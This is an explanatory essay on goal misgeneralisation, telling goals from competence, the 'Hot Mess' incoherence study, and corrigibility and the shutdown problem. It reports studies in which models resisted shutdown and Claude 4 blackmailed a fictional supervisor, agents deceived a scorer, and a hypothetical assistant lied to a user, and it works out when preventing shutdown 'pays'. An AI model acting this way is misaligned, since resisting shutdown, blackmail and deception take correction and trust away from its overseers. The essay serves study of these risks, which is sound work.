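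Goals learned in the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the target's value only until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and shape gains four times as much value as colour. Training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 8 and redness 2. If the next target is a black cross, it is already worth 8, so only 2 points remain to be learned, of which 1.6 go to the cross and 0.4 to blackness. Redness keeps its 2 points, so an agent offered a red ring and a black ring will tend to choose the red one, even though its latest training rewarded only a black object.

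Their fitted model is more complicated, but it predicted agents' choices from their training histories. When fitted only to single-stage histories, it also predicted choices after two-stage ones. This is encouraging because developers could test for a wrong goal more efficiently if they knew which one to expect. The evidence is limited to one kind of network and one algorithm in simple mazes, with a single training run per history, so the model is still far from a method for chatbots.

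### When better predictions make things worse

Some agents plan with a learned transition model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. The reward model is part of the agent and can be wrong even if the reward during training was right. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a better transition model would probably reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions can increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

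This argument is conceptual, offered without an experiment, and it does not imply that better predictions always do harm. Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward model favours lit porches. With a poor map, the robot reaches its chosen porch 40% of the time and otherwise returns to the depot with the parcel. With a good map, it reaches the porch 95% of the time. A returned parcel costs the firm £1, and one left at the wrong house costs £5.

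If the lit porch is at the wrong house, the expected cost is 0.4 × £5 + 0.6 × £1 = £2.60 with the poor map and £4.80 with the good one. If it is at the right house, only returned parcels cost anything, so the expected cost is £0.60 with the poor map and £0.05 with the good one. Despite the wrong goal, the good map saves money on average as long as lit porches mislead the robot on less than a fifth of its deliveries. Above a fifth, it makes the robot more expensive. A developer who tests only on streets where the lights are reliable will see the saving and have no reason to suspect that the good map could raise costs elsewhere.

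### Can broader training repair the goal?

Training on more varied situations helps only if the variety is of the right kind. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to handle new levels but not to look for the coin. It needed levels in which the coin and the end of the level were apart, and a few randomly placed coins were enough to correct most of the failure.

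Situations where a proxy goal earns less reward than the intended goal can also be too rare in training to correct the model. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese in a maze but might learn a proxy goal, going to the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. The paper calls a maze "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can lose the mouse a substantial part of the intended reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets only within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. If the cheese is always elsewhere once the model is in use, the same mouse could lose nearly all the reward.

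Their first theorem generalises this. If the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy completely in use. This can happen even when the goals differ very slightly in training, whereas goal-environment ambiguity requires them to be exactly tied.

Their proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses the mazes. The adversary looks for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible result in a maze and the result that the current policy gets. In symbols, if V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in maze θ, the regret is

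G(π; θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Training then searches for the policy with the lowest maximum regret over all possible mixtures of mazes, an approach called minimax regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to find it. An adversary that only looked for low rewards might pick mazes in which a wall surrounds the cheese, where every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn.

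The second theorem says that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in use, whatever mixture of these mazes it meets. The reason is short. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in all of them, so a policy within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε everywhere. (If the mouse can see only part of the maze, the guarantee is weaker.)

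This is the distributionally robust loss from earlier, with regret as the loss and every mixture of mazes as the family of distributions. It shows that robustness can be evidence about a model's goals in some cases. If robustness is measured by the intended reward, and the perturbations include every situation where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior, a robust policy cannot be pursuing a harmful proxy in any of those situations. Testing only on streets where the porch lights are always right cannot rule out such a proxy.

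The experiments support the theory, with some failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Models trained with ordinary random sampling learned the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most advanced adversary succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, but only when it could calculate the best possible result exactly.

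Developers can rarely calculate that for a real task, so they have to estimate it, for instance from the best score the agent has achieved in a level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimate is too low, and a serious failure looks like a small one. In the game with keys and chests, this underestimate made the same adversary do worse than random sampling.

Even a perfect adversary helps only if it can reach situations in which the intended goal and the proxy differ. When the training levels contained none, regret-based training worked only if the adversary could create one by editing a level. The reward must also be correct in those unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. And the situations the model meets in use must belong to the space from which the adversary chooses.

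These demands are reasonable for the delivery robot, because a simulator can switch porch lights on and off and check the address. The second demand is much harder to meet when people cannot judge the work. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" fit the training data equally well. The two goals differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. An adversary that found such code would make matters worse, because the engineer would reward the wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

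Reaching the right situations can be just as difficult, because so much stays constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID pandemic. She always met friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" fitted her training data equally well. When she later asks for a video call, the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant by making a false claim about vaccines. A developer could easily have simulated a pandemic, but would have had to think of it first. Clean water and the absence of a major war were also constant during training. With an adversary, developers don't have to list every dangerous combination, but the adversary can only vary what someone has built into the simulator.

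If developers can't find a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour, they can still try to detect when the training data doesn't settle which goal the model learned. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. A model that goes to the lit porch and one that goes to the right address would agree on all the old streets and disagree where the neighbour's light is on, so the robot should ask there. The method fails if every model in the collection has learned to go to the lit porch, and the models in a large, varied collection may disagree so often that the robot makes very few deliveries.

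## Whether goals and competence can be told apart

A developer whose delivery system leaves parcels on the wrong doorstep has to find out whether it lacks skill or has the wrong goal, because the two problems need different remedies. The claim that a robust system can pursue the wrong objective depends on the same distinction, since it treats some failures as successful pursuit of a different goal. The distinction may not hold, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goal and skill, some errors seem to be of both kinds, and a system's failures may be too erratic to serve any goal.

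### Four explanations for one robot

A person's behaviour reflects both what they value and how well they pursue it, so anyone who infers one has to guess at the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states this difficulty as a theorem. It describes a person by a reward R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π.

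The same description works for the delivery robot. Suppose its parcel is always for number 6, and it must choose between numbers 6 and 8. The porch light is on at number 6 on Oak Street and at number 8 on Elm Street, and the robot goes to the lit house both times. The table gives four pairs that produce this behaviour, with the reward for going to number 6 listed before the reward for number 8.

| What has value | Oak Street | Elm Street | How the planner chooses |
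|---|---|---|---|
| A lit porch | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| The right address | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Mistakes the lit house for number 6 |
| A dark porch | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Goes to the light whatever the reward |

The first row describes a competent robot with the wrong goal, and the second describes an incompetent robot with the right one. Testing on more streets would not tell the two apart, because all four robots go to the lit porch on every street.

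The theorem generalises this to any policy π and any reward: some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces π no matter what reward it receives, as in the last row. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. If a machine watches people in order to serve them, then whatever policy it follows, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward it cannot rule out.

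The first row also rewards the robot for exactly what it does, which is a problem because one can write such a row for any behaviour. Every failure, including a robot driving into a pond, could then be described as competent pursuit of a different goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help tell goals and competence apart, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines turn it into the first or the last row. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so the perverse robot that values dark porches is about as simple as the one that values lit ones. For people, they argue, the sensible explanation is longer than these degenerate ones because it has to record so many biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers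 affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include how much more. This claim about people is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

### What developers know besides behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others have made, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The probabilities that Langosco and colleagues assigned in advance to rewards and "devices" serve the same purpose for their grid-world agents.

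Developers also face an easier task than the one in the theorem, because they already know what they intended and don't have to infer it from the robot. They need to know whether the robot could have done it, and they can find out by intervening, as in the tuning test that Shah and colleagues use to define capability. If tuning the robot on ten streets like Elm Street is enough to make it go to number 6 every time, it could very probably read the numbers all along.

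Changing a language model's prompt may be enough to tell its goals and competence apart. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model that answered science questions correctly under one label and refused the same questions under another. We can conclude that it had the ability in both cases without a theory of rationality.

Sometimes developers know the goal because they wrote it into the program. For example, a robot might have a hand-written reward for reaching the right address and a search procedure that looks only three metres ahead. When it reaches a long fence, it finds no nearby step that brings it closer to the address, so it stays there. An observer who assumed that the robot plans perfectly would infer that its goal is to stand beside fences. But the engineers can read the reward in the code, and when they extend the search to thirty metres, the robot goes round the fence. This is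 clearly a failure of competence, and attributing it to a strange goal would only make it harder to see how to fix it.

The theorem still holds after these experiments, because the robot's response to tuning is more behaviour, and a sufficiently contrived planner can fit that as well. Ruling out such planners requires an assumption, for example that a skill which appears after ten examples was mostly there before. This assumption is modest, and developers can check it on robots whose abilities they know. So goals cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions, but people who can experiment on the system can still use the distinction between goals and competence. If tuning fails, however, the robot may lack the skill or the developers may have tuned it badly.

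Published examples don't always come with such experiments. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the examples of goal misgeneralisation available at the time "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". She reports a similar doubt about specification gaming. When a language model trained to predict the next word states a falsehood, it may be scoring well on the wrong objective, or it may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. One researcher she interviewed called the choice between these readings a matter of judgement. Experiments could often make this choice clearer. For example, if the model answers correctly once the prompt asks for accuracy above all, its earlier error did not come from a lack of knowledge.

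### Errors that look like both

Image classifiers make the distinction harder to draw. Suppose most houses numbered 8 in the training photographs have enamel signs from one maker, with a faint speckle that people overlook. A network that learns to read house numbers may well use the speckle, because it helps identify 8s. Someone could then make the robot read a 6 as an 8 by copying the speckle onto it. We could say that the network failed to read the number, or that it succeeded at detecting the speckle, which had been useful throughout training.

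Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. To test this, they made a training set in which only such patterns predicted the label. They gave each image a small adversarial change towards another class and labelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images still did well on ordinary ones, so the patterns must have contained real information about the classes. The team also built a training set that kept only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced networks with a fair amount of resistance to attack.

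On this account, a network that misclassifies an adversarial example has done what its loss rewarded. The error comes from a mismatch between the patterns that predict labels in the data and the ones people want it to use. Ilyas and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data. That sounds much more like a problem with the objective than a lack of skill.

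Others doubt that non-robust features fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features are less useful than natural image features, because a network can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a second group of adversarial images that don't directly use non-robust features. It calls these "adversarial bugs" because they seem to exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights. For example, a scribble that resembles no number in the training data might make one network read a 6 as an 8 but have no effect on another network.

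The two explanations suggest different repairs. Asking a person whenever two networks disagree should catch many blind spots, because these are specific to one network's weights. It would not catch the speckle error if both networks had learned to rely on speckle, and longer training on the same photographs could strengthen that reliance. To fix this error, developers need new photographs or a loss that penalises reliance on small details.

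Whether the speckle error counts as a failure of competence depends on how precisely the objective is stated. The network meets the objective "predict the labels of photographs like these" but not "read numbers as people do", because it learned to use something else. A system that only assigns labels has little other behaviour that could settle which description is better. This limits the two-way division of failures, but the main argument still holds, because under either description, high accuracy on photographs like these would not show that the network reads numbers as people do.

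"Goal misgeneralisation" is a loose label that covers at least two kinds of failure. One robot may have learned a single goal that is slightly off because it has the wrong concept of an address, for example treating the lit house as the addressee's house. Another may have no concept of an address, only tendencies to stay near walls, avoid dark patches and slow down at steps, which together brought it to the right door on every training street. Human evolution resembles the second case more closely, because early humans had no concept of leaving descendants that later generations could misapply.

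The two faults also need different remedies. Clearer examples of what counts as the right address should help the first robot, but the second needs training that makes it pursue addresses at all. Neither fault is sure to disappear as systems learn more. A language model can explain well what people mean by a safe delivery while its behaviour in a delivery task fits some other goal.

### Failures that serve no goal

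A robot with several tendencies might act differently each time they conflict. If most failures of advanced systems were like that, the worry about competent pursuit of a wrong goal would be less pressing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether they are. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme.

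They repeated the same tasks many times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training many models, but the researchers kept one model fixed and varied the random sampling of its output and, in some tests, the examples in its prompt. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if the errors come entirely from scatter.

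If a question has four options and A is correct, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) represents the correct answer. Vectors of the same form represent the model's answers. A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between that average and the correct answer is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of the model's answers is 0.

A model that chooses B, C and D equally often has an average answer of (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its bias² is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. The squared distance from each answer to that average is (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3, so the variance is 2/3.

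| Model's choices | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C or D, equally often | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Even a model that scatters its answers over all the wrong options has an error-incoherence of only a third, because avoiding the right answer every time is itself a consistent error. When the model in the last row errs, it always errs in the same direction, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9. If a model chooses one particular wrong option with probability q and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence is 1 − q, which is its accuracy. With squared errors, a model can therefore become more "incoherent" just by making the same mistake less often.

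### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions on safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For SWE-bench, they recorded which tests each repair passed. For their main multiple-choice results, they measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared error gave the same overall pattern.

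Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer half showed substantially more incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The arithmetic of the last row cannot easily explain this result, because the longer attempts would have to be more accurate.

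Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. When the researchers combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent cannot use this method after it has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

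The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Accuracy also improved fastest on the hardest questions, so the drop in consistency there may partly result from the models making fewer mistakes. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on MMLU, but Llama 3 models' errors did not become less consistent on the hardest questions.

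In another experiment, researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. According to the researchers, the networks learned the correct objective before they could follow it reliably over a long sequence. The paper also includes a survey in which people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This shows how the respondents use the words, but it is weak evidence about future AI systems.

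The paper concludes that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the measure misses

Varied actions can serve a single goal. A robot that always seeks the lit porch may take a different route each evening, so researchers would find variance in its routes but none in where it leaves the parcel. Varying actions can even be the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player is deliberately unpredictable, and would look highly incoherent to someone who assessed only the moves.

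Conversely, a consistent error need not reflect a goal. A robot with a scratched lens may read every 6 as an 8. Its errors are all bias, but they come from a lack of competence, and a new lens would fix them. Bias and variance therefore do not match wrong goals and poor skills, although the paper introduces them as corresponding to misalignment and incoherence.

This mismatch is a main theme of the published criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the paper switches between a technical and an everyday meaning of "incoherence". He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could be extremely effective. He also thinks most of the experiments show coherence staying level or rising with model size, and that the failure of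 small networks to imitate an optimiser is evidence about their ability, not about what a powerful system would be inclined to do.

Two of the researchers replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The other accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper, arguing that measured trends predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the blog post, which now reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. That wording fits the evidence well. The study's evidence about longer reasoning is considerably stronger than its evidence about larger models.

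They also disagreed about deception. RobertM expects a model that behaves well in tests and pursues another goal afterwards to look incoherent but friendly, because testers would see only its honest mistakes. The researcher answered that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. Both are right, but about different tests, since the bias appears only if the sample includes situations in which the model acts on the other goal.

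Even the finding about reasoning length has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. This explanation weakens the inference that long reasoning makes models less coherent, but the correlation between reasoning length and scatter still holds and can still be used to predict scatter on similar questions.

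*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates three possible causes of the scatter. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up a fact it needed, or take in everything relevant and still act badly. To tell these apart, the post suggests that researchers repeat the instruction just before the decision, or prompt the agent to gather information first, and see which failures remain. It predicts that forgotten instructions cause most of the incoherence but reports no data. The proposal is still sensible because it replaces a single score with interventions like the tuning test for the robot. If an agent behaves well after a reminder, it probably did not have the wrong goal.

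Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. Their results are no reason to worry less about the second kind, because their tasks came with answer keys or unit tests, and they believe misspecification played no meaningful part. Where objectives are poor, they worry that the second kind will become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer other errors. They therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking.

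### Evidence from later work

Later research does not fully support either side. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) studied how language models rate teaching from classroom transcripts. Much of the variation in their errors depended on particular combinations of model, transcript and rating item or prompt, and a further 24% was specific to the individual case. The models were erratic in this respect, and switching to another model or prompt did not reliably fix the errors. Yet they often erred in the same direction on the same item and transcript, even when the size of the error differed. The models seem to apply the same mistaken standard for good teaching when rating transcripts, which an overall measure of scatter could easily hide.

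*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, choosing questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. This is some evidence against the view that advanced models are an incoherent "hot mess", though sticking to one opinion is easier than completing a long task without error.

Models fine-tuned on narrow material to produce a particular fault did much worse, and often took incompatible positions on AI safety and other topics. The paper suggests that many of these models may simply be broken. If so, we should be careful with experiments that fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples and then describe it as having a bad goal, because the model may have no stable goal.

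The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to describe as a mess, because hundreds of them took many different actions to deceive the same scorer. A measure of how much their actions varied would not have captured this shared aim.

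## Why robustness does not make a system controllable

When hundreds of agents work towards an aim that nobody wanted, the people in charge need to be able to stop them, wherever the aim came from. A system is controllable if authorised people can direct, correct, interrupt and shut it down. Robustness does not provide this and can work against it, because a robust system keeps going despite interference, which may include a person's attempt to stop it.

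### Controllability and corrigibility

Controllability depends on the whole arrangement around a system. A delivery robot is easier to control if it has a stop button, someone watches it, and that person can reach the button in time. Corrigibility concerns the system's own part in the arrangement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the term to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set at least four requirements:

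- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a corrigible agent more briefly, as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Under either definition, a robot that obeys its stop button but persuades everyone not to press it is not corrigible.

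A robot can be controllable without being corrigible. If its battery lasts only an hour and only the firm can recharge it, the firm can stop it even if it resists. Conversely, a fully corrigible robot is out of control if nobody notices what it is doing.

### Interruption as a disturbance

When we call a system robust, we mean that certain perturbations should not reduce its performance. Suppose a firm trains a robot to make deliveries despite rain, potholes and crowds. If the reward depends only on delivery, the robot has the same reason to overcome a person pressing its stop button as it has to overcome a pothole, since both make delivery less likely. If testers counted attempts to stop the robot as perturbations, a robot that delivered anyway would get the highest robustness score.

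Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the robot's objective, a shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will shut the robot down first. If the robot allows this, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can rule out a shutdown at a cost of k, its score is 10 − k. Prevention therefore pays whenever it costs less than 2. More generally, for a task worth V and a shutdown probability of p, prevention pays when

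k < p × V.

Saying that the robot has a "reason" to prevent the shutdown means only that doing so raises the score it maximises, which can be true even if the robot does not fear death or dislike people.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal of promoting human welfare would have no reason to kill its overseers but might still gain by making them less likely to intervene. Suppose ten people oversee a system that serves a million, and its objective adds up everyone's welfare equally. Even if reducing oversight deprived those ten of all their welfare, the total would fall by only about one part in 100,000. Clark's argument assumes that the agent sees no value in correction, either as evidence about its goal or as a remedy for its own mistakes. He also says that the agent has an incentive to reduce oversight only if some way of doing so would, on balance,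 advance its goal.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down weakens its incentive to prevent the button press, but too large a reward gives it an incentive to cause one. Let c be its score for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the robot does not interfere, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × c. Preventing the press gives it a higher score if the effort takes off less than 0.2 × (10 − c). A reward of 4 lowers this threshold from 2 to 1.2. With a reward of 15, the robot does better by getting the button pressed, because a certain shutdown is worth 15 and leaving the press to chance is worth only 11. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results, and warn that an agent with too high a reward might deliberately do harm so that someone presses the button.

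At exactly 10, the robot gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. But it also has no reason to put any effort into repairing a broken button, so it fails the third requirement for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues are sceptical about penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because these leave the incentive in place and reward the agent for finding behaviour that the penalty's wording does not cover. In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

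The calculation assumes that the robot maximises a fixed objective, can foresee a shutdown and has some means of preventing it. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to program simple systems to stop, and that the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider the alternatives. The calculation also assumes that the robot learns nothing from a person's decision to press the button about whether the task is worth finishing.

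### A reason to defer

In real life, a request to stop usually carries information. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to telling a dog to drop something it wants to eat. Once its owner has spoken, the dog would rather let go. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about the consequences for people should take it into account.

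*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose objective is to maximise a person's utility, but which has incomplete information about that utility. Given a possible action worth U to the person, the robot has three options. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

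Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a delivery is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is harmful and worth −20, perhaps because the parcel contains something dangerous. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for a person who knows which case it is and decides correctly, it will deliver only when the delivery is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The chance of a shutdown is 0.2, as before, but now the shutdown happens only when it prevents harm, so blocking it would reduce the expected value from 8 to 4.

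If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e. That is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. If the robot is more confident, e must be much lower for waiting to be better.

| Robot's confidence that the delivery is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
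|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action of value U proceed, and π′(U) its slope. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

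Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's own best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions follow the true value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning. If the person's decisions have nothing to do with U, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. The person is then just another disturbance, as in the earlier calculation.

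Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But a robot with misplaced confidence will also fail to defer to a competent adult. A delivery robot that is certain it has the right address has no reason to listen to a customer who shouts that it has the wrong house, unless it believes that customers never err. Making the robot more uncertain would make it more willing to listen, but too much uncertainty would make it useless because it could no longer tell which actions are worth proposing.

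The game assumes that the person is roughly rational and knows enough about the action to judge it. It also assumes that the decision happens once and that the person's response is the robot's only further source of information. A robot that could learn what people want in some other way would have less reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes a particular pattern of human error and a bell curve for the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these two assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and errors. In that solution, the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

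A deeper assumption is that the robot aims at the person's utility and interprets the evidence about it correctly. Soares and colleagues had already objected that developers could get this wrong. Their example is a system meant to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" but unsure how to do so. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty encourages deference only if the system treats the person's objection as evidence about what it should do.

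### How much the theory establishes

Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind fall well short of showing that people could not shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respecting people's wishes, so we can't tell what it will do just from the fact that survival would help it achieve one of them. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals.

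Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on in several ways, and show that most of the reward functions compatible with its training may favour carrying on. But this makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce each of those reward functions. He replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, although it has never seen one.

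These are good objections to a prediction of catastrophe, but the claim that robustness does not make a system controllable does not depend on that prediction. It requires only that some objectives give a system a reason to avoid interruption and that a robustness test does not rule those objectives out. An agent that respects requests to stop is controllable because of its objective, and a steady score on deliveries does not measure that objective.

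Thorstad also worries about how much the proposed remedies reduce performance. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would gain nothing by postponing a shutdown. In small grid games, this worked almost perfectly by the researchers' own measures. But if such an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one, it will choose each length half the time and collect 1.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects two. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on how often real systems resist shutdown.

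### Experiments with shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

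Instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When a prompt told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to shut down. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable replacement, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

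The results fit the simple calculation better. The models had a task to finish, and nobody had given them a reason to value the interruption. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this is a single study, and that most of the remaining trouble came from one of the thirteen models. These points count against reading the experiment as evidence of self-preservation. They are less reassuring about control, because people may not have time in an emergency to find the wording that works.

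Other experiments are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) made a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that a preference for "keep" does not demonstrate a motive or objective of self-preservation. In a better-known experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

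In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the blackmail study and 18 others. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment. They point out that the models in the blackmail study sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than for themselves, and that only a harmful act could preserve the goal in that scenario. Role-play and instruction-following remain possible explanations for the models' behavior.

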